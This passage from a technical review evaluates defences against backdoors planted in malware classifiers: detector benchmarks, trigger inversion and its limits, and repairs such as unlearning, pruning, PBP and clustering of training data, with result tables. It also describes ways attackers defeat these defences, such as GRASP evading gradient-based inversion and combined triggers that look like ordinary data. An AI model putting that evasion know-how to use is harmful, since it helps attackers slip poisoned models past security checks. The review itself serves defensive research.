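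The teams had to do little of this guesswork because NIST made the labelled and withheld models of each round in the same way. A detector could learn, for example, that Android triggers always consist of permissions and hardware requests. The AUC of 0.99 applies to that setting, and an attacker who used other features might be much harder to catch.

The evaluators tested how well detectors transfer by running the detectors from each of three early image rounds on models from the other rounds. SRI's detectors for the last of these rounds did well on that round's models but poorly on models from the two earlier rounds. Detectors from a team that included Purdue and Rutgers universities transferred better as the program went on.

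Other results are more encouraging. SRI's detector for reinforcement learning had an AUC of 0.99 in one environment and 0.98 in a new one without adjustment. Another method sorts the weights in each layer by size, because the order of neurons is arbitrary, and then fits a linear classifier. On small networks that recognize pictures of clothing, it had an AUC above 0.95 with only 20 example models. Its AUC was as high as 0.99 even when the triggers in the example models differed from those in the test models. No one seems to have tested this method on malware classifiers whose triggers differ in kind from those in the examples.

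A team from the University of California San Diego proposed a test that can work without example models. The last layer of a network has one row of weights for each class. A universal backdoor tends to increase the sum of the row for the attacker's class, because that class has to accept triggered inputs of every kind. The test looks for an unusual row sum with Dixon's statistic,

Q = distance from the suspected outlier to its nearest neighbour / range of all the values.

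With only two classes, the distance and the range are the same number, so Q is 1 for every malware classifier, clean or poisoned.

Even with good example models, the customer has to choose the score above which to treat a model as poisoned, and probably far fewer than half of the models on the market are poisoned. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 are, and that the detector's scores are normally distributed with equal spread for clean and poisoned models. With an AUC of 0.99, a threshold can then catch 95% of poisoned models while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. That gives 9 or 10 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so roughly one alarm in six is correct. With an AUC of 0.71, the corresponding threshold catches 65% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 35% of clean ones, so only about one alarm in 54 is correct.

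A recovered trigger would help identify false alarms, because the customer could insert it into working malware and test its effect. The Indiana team, whose detector also examined weights, considers the lack of such evidence a weakness of weight analysis. The team suggests using weight analysis to screen many models quickly, then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones. For malware classifiers, the second step would need an inversion method that works with their features. The security rounds did not test such a method.

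### Limits of inversion

Reese and colleagues list limits of trigger inversion that apply to all kinds of models. The search assumes a consistent trigger that is small in feature space. It needs a lot of computation and careful tuning, and it works poorly when several triggers lead to the same class or when a trigger cannot be distinguished from ordinary data.

The security rounds contain examples of some of these cases. A PDF trigger that uses 30 of 135 features is not small, and a combined trigger is designed to look like ordinary data. Malware classifiers are also especially likely to have several triggers for one class, because two attackers who independently poison the same training data will both want their malware classified as "benign". A search might then return one attacker's trigger, the other's, or a mixture of features from both.

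An attacker who controls the training can also make the search for a trigger fail. The Indiana team developed GRASP, a way of planting a backdoor that changes how the model's output varies around triggered inputs, so that following gradients no longer leads to the trigger. The team reports that GRASP evaded gradient-based inversion while the backdoor remained effective. This matters more to a customer who buys a finished model than to a company that trains its own on files from strangers, because those strangers control only part of the data.

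## Repairing a classifier with or without the recovered trigger

A defender who has recovered a trigger can retrain the classifier to ignore it, block files that carry it, or use it to look for the poisoned training files. An inexact trigger is often good enough for retraining but rarely for blocking. Other methods repair a classifier without recovering a trigger, which matters for malware because trigger searches there have recovered so few.

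### Retraining on triggered samples

Wang and colleagues followed Neural Cleanse with a repair they call unlearning. They usually took a clean sample of 10% of the training images and added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of them. They kept the correct labels, so a stop sign with the trigger was still labelled a stop sign, and trained the network on the sample once. For comparison, they repeated the repair with the attacker's original trigger and with no trigger. The table shows how often the original trigger worked before and after each repair.

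| Network | Before | Reconstructed trigger | Original trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| Faces (YouTube) | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.1% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
| Faces, square trigger (neuron attack) | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Faces, watermark trigger (neuron attack) | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

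Repair with the reconstructed trigger worked almost as well as repair with the original, even for the last two networks, where the two triggers looked different and appeared in different places. Clean images alone did little against the first four backdoors. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, and the repair took a tenth to a hundredth of the computation of training from scratch.

Unlearning can remove only the trigger features that the search has found. In the Android test by Tian and colleagues, Neural Cleanse recovered none of the 16 planted features, so retraining on its result would probably have left the backdoor in place. Retraining might also have made the classifier worse by training it to disregard ordinary signs of benign software.

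### Two features out of three

Suppose an attacker's trigger consists of a version number, a section size and a build date, and the classifier adds up contributions, with a total above zero meaning "malicious". The search finds only the version number and the section size, because those two are enough to make most malware pass. The defender writes both values into the vectors of known malware, labels them malicious and retrains. For one of the attacker's files, the contributions might change as follows:

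| Part of the file | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the trigger | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Version number (recovered) | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| Section size (recovered) | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Build date (not recovered) | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| **Total** | **−1.7** | **+1.8** |

The classifier now detects the file, although the defender never learned about the build date.

Suppose he also blocks every file that has both values. His customers run a million different benign programs, of which 1,000 have both values by chance and only five also have the build date. A filter using the full trigger would block only those five, but his filter blocks all 1,000, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Anderson and Roth set that rate as the limit for an entire classifier. The retrained classifier blocks fewer of these programs because it weighs the two values together with everything else in the file,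 and most of the 1,000 have other features that mark them as benign.

A filter can also miss the attacker's files if it matches only the exact value that the search returned. If the classifier is an ensemble of decision trees, the search may return a section size that differs from the attacker's but falls in the same range. Retraining would still work because the trees treat both sizes alike.

Retraining fails if the search recovers only part of the trigger and the remaining features are enough to get a file past the classifier. If the build date had contributed −3.0, the search would have returned it alone. After the defender retrained on the build date, the other two features would still contribute −3.8, enough for the attacker's file to pass. The defender should therefore repeat the search on the retrained classifier.

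### Filters and pruning on images

Wang and colleagues built their filter on neuron activations, which they found were more similar between the original and reconstructed triggers than the pixels were. The filter measures the activation of the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger, and it rejects inputs that activate them too strongly. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed less than 2% of triggered images on the first four networks, but 4.3% and 28.5% on the two from the neuron attack. A 5% false-alarm rate would block 50,000 of the million benign programs in the example.

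They also tried pruning, which switches off the neurons that react most to the reconstructed trigger. After they switched off 30% of the neurons in one layer of the face network with the square trigger, the reconstructed trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the original still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who had only the reconstructed trigger to test with would have thought the repair nearly successful. Unlearning does better here because training can adjust any weight in the network, including those that the reconstructed trigger affects only slightly.

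### Finding the poisoned files

A company that has its training data can search the benign-labelled files for the recovered values. Suppose 3,000 of its 300,000 benign-labelled files are poisoned, and the version number and section size also occur together in 300 ordinary ones. Removing all 3,300 loses only 0.1% of the ordinary benign files, so false matches do much less harm here than in a filter. A combined trigger could match many more ordinary files, because harmless programs share its values.

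Finding the poisoned files also makes the repair last, because a company that keeps them may plant the backdoor again the next time it retrains the classifier. The files are evidence too, since upload records may show where they came from.

### How PBP repairs a network

PBP, by Nguyen and colleagues, needs the suspect network's weights and a set of clean samples, but not the trigger. It assumes a small part of the network carries the backdoor. The networks it repairs contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through them and store the mean and variance those values had during training. If the training data were poisoned, these statistics also reflect the poisoned samples.

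1. PBP trains a new network of the same design from scratch on the clean samples. It minimizes

   *L* = *L*(classification) + α · *L*(alignment),

   where the alignment loss measures how far the mean and variance in each layer differ from those of the suspect network. The new network therefore learns to detect malware while imitating the suspect's internal statistics.

2. PBP records which weights have the largest gradients during this training and marks the top 5% in each layer as suspicious. It then discards the new network.

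3. It adds random noise to the weights of the suspect network. Without this disturbance, further training often leads back to the backdoor, even on clean data.

4. It trains the suspect network on the clean samples, alternating ordinary steps with steps of the form

   θ ← θ − η · *m* · *g*,

   where θ is a weight, *g* its gradient and η the learning rate. The factor *m* is −1 for suspicious weights and 1 for the others, so the suspicious weights move in the direction that increases the loss. Reversing them at every step would do too much damage to ordinary detection.

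Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP against the explanation-guided attack with a combined trigger on Windows vectors from EMBER. On Android vectors, they tested it against Jigsaw Puzzle, which was used to protect the Kuguo family. They compared PBP with five simpler ways of training a network further. One trained the whole network, another only the last layer, and a third only the earlier layers. A fourth reset the last layer before training the whole network, and the fifth, FST, pushed the last layer's weights away from their original values. All six methods received clean samples amounting to 10% of the training data.

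| Data | Poisoned share | Attack success before | After best simpler method | After PBP | Accuracy before | Accuracy after PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 0.5% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 17.8% | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| Windows | 1% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 15.4% | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Windows | 2% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 17.8% | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| Windows | 5% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 17.6% | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| Android | 0.5% | 82.9% | 70.4% | 3.8% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
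| Android | 1% | 99.9% | 97.1% | 13.3% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Android | 2% | 99.5% | 0.01% | 4.7% | 98.6% | 96.6% |
| Android | 5% | 99.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

PBP was the only method that worked on Windows files or on lightly poisoned Android data. With 2% of the Android data poisoned, FST removed the backdoor more completely than PBP and kept accuracy at 98.6%. The lightest poisoning tested was 0.5%, five times the 0.1% that Yang and colleagues needed for most of their selective backdoors.

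### What the lost accuracy means

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to benign files that the repaired network classifies as malicious. Half of the Windows test files are benign, so if all the additional errors are false positives, a loss of 2.5 percentage points in accuracy means that another 5% of benign files are misclassified, which is too many for most security products. On Android, 20 more rounds of ordinary training raised accuracy back to between 97.5% and 98.2%, and the attack success rate stayed below 9%.

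The false alarms also make the Windows result harder to interpret. A network trained only on clean data already missed at least 70% of the triggered malware, because combined triggers work partly as evasion. After PBP, the poisoned network missed only 15% to 18%. Some of this improvement may come from the network labeling more files malicious in general. One could test this by lowering the unrepaired network's threshold until it raised as many false alarms as the repaired one, then measuring the attack again, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report doing so.

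The claim that PBP needs only 1% of the training data is based on the Android experiments. With about 1,000 clean apps, the attack success rate fell to between 0.7% and 4%, but accuracy also fell, to between 91.3% and 95.7%. About 90% of the apps are benign, so at 91.3% accuracy the repaired network may have raised false alarms on 8% of the benign apps.

The clean samples also need variety. When they included malware from only three families, the trigger still worked every time, but with about 30 families it worked 0.6% of the time. When less than 1% of the samples were malware, it worked 49% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest collecting samples from public archives. However, they assume the defender can make sure the samples are clean, and leave the effect of poisoned samples to future work.

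Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues found a similar dependence on clean data when they adapted another repair, Selective Amnesia, to a neural network that detects botnet traffic. This method trains the network on random labels to erase both its original task and the backdoor, then retrains it for that task on clean data. A clean set equal to 1% of the training data did not stop the attack. With 5%, the attack success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% did not eliminate the attack.

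### Repairing the training data instead

Their own method clusters the benign-labelled training samples and accepts the clusters with the lowest loss first. It doesn't require a reserve of clean data or a particular type of classifier, but it does require the whole training set.

The defender chooses the few features to cluster on by fitting a decision tree to part of the data. The clustering algorithm, OPTICS, doesn't need the number of groups set in advance and can find both dense and sparse groups.

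The method can treat the last 20% of clusters as suspicious, or it can look for clusters whose loss changes abnormally once the model has trained on them. For the second option, it computes

*z* = (Δ − μ) / σ,

where Δ is the change in a cluster's loss, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes seen so far. If losses typically change by −0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a cluster whose loss changes by −0.45 has *z* = −7. Values below −2 count as suspicious.

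The defender can discard the suspicious clusters or patch them. Patching replaces the most important features of each sample with values from accepted samples and leaves its other features unchanged, so that the final classifier can still learn from unusual benign software. The table shows the results for ensembles of decision trees. For flows, the trigger occupied the most important features without disguise. For Windows files, it was an independent trigger.

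| Data | Treatment | Attack success without defence | With defence | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flows | Discard last 20% of clusters | 51–88% | 0–6% | 0.02–0.21% |
| Flows | Patch last 20% | 51–88% | 0–11% | 0–0.08% |
| Flows | Discard clusters with abnormal loss changes | 51–88% | 0–53% | 0–0.01% |
| Windows | Discard last 20% of clusters | 25–99% | 6–21% | 2.0–2.1% |
| Windows | Patch last 20% | 25–59% | 25–68% | about 1.6% |
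| Windows | Discard clusters with abnormal loss changes | 25–99% | 6–7% | 2.0–2.1% |

Neither way of choosing clusters is better on both kinds of data. The abnormal-loss test did best on Windows files, but up to 53% of the attacks on network flows still worked. Patching sometimes made the attack on Windows files more successful. With a combined trigger and 1% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate rose from 9% to 36%. These figures are averages over very few runs, and the paper doesn't explain the increase.

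Discarding clusters also worked badly for a neural network that classified network flows. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious traffic detected, was 46% to 65%, compared with 86% to 97% for the trees. When the trigger imitated ordinary connections, the method accepted 31% to 65% of the poisoned samples as clean.

### What each repair requires and leaves behind

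| Repair | What the defender needs | Works on decision trees | What an analyst learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | A recovered trigger and correctly labelled samples | Yes, by training new trees | Feature values to test in real malware |
| PBP | The network's weights and varied clean samples | No | Which weights looked suspicious |
| Clustering | All the training data and time to train many models | Yes | Groups of suspicious training files |

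A customer who bought a neural network can repair it with PBP, but he still won't know whether it had a backdoor or who the attacker was protecting. The weights PBP marks don't correspond to named features. He could run his archive through the network before and after the repair and examine the files whose verdict changed from benign to malicious. These should include triggered malware, but they would also include thousands of harmless files if the repair raised false alarms by 5%.

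The clustering method leaves better evidence of the trigger, because files in a poisoned cluster share the trigger's values. An analyst who found the right cluster could read off at least part of the trigger and test it on known malware. With 700 clusters, however, the last 20% amount to 140, most of them harmless. Repair can also help with recovery, as in *Pick your Poison*, which uses a repaired copy of the network as the reference in its search for a trigger.

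### How thoroughly researchers have tested the repairs

There seem to be no independent tests of PBP or the 2026 clustering method. Utomo and colleagues cite the clustering method but ran only three older kinds of filter. Their triggers that evade an Isolation Forest and still succeed most of the time would be a good test of the clustering method. Xin and colleagues pruned a byte-level network and then trained it on clean data, with little success.

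Research on other kinds of models gives reasons for caution. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) cites experiments in which repaired models had a low attack success rate but quickly regained the backdoor. It also argues that overall accuracy can hide losses in individual classes. This may be true of PBP on Windows, where accuracy on benign files could have fallen twice as much as overall accuracy. *SoK* surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers almost never test a defence against an attacker who knows about it. PBP's inventors did not run such a test. Neither did Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues for their clustering method, although they describe how an attacker might adapt to it.
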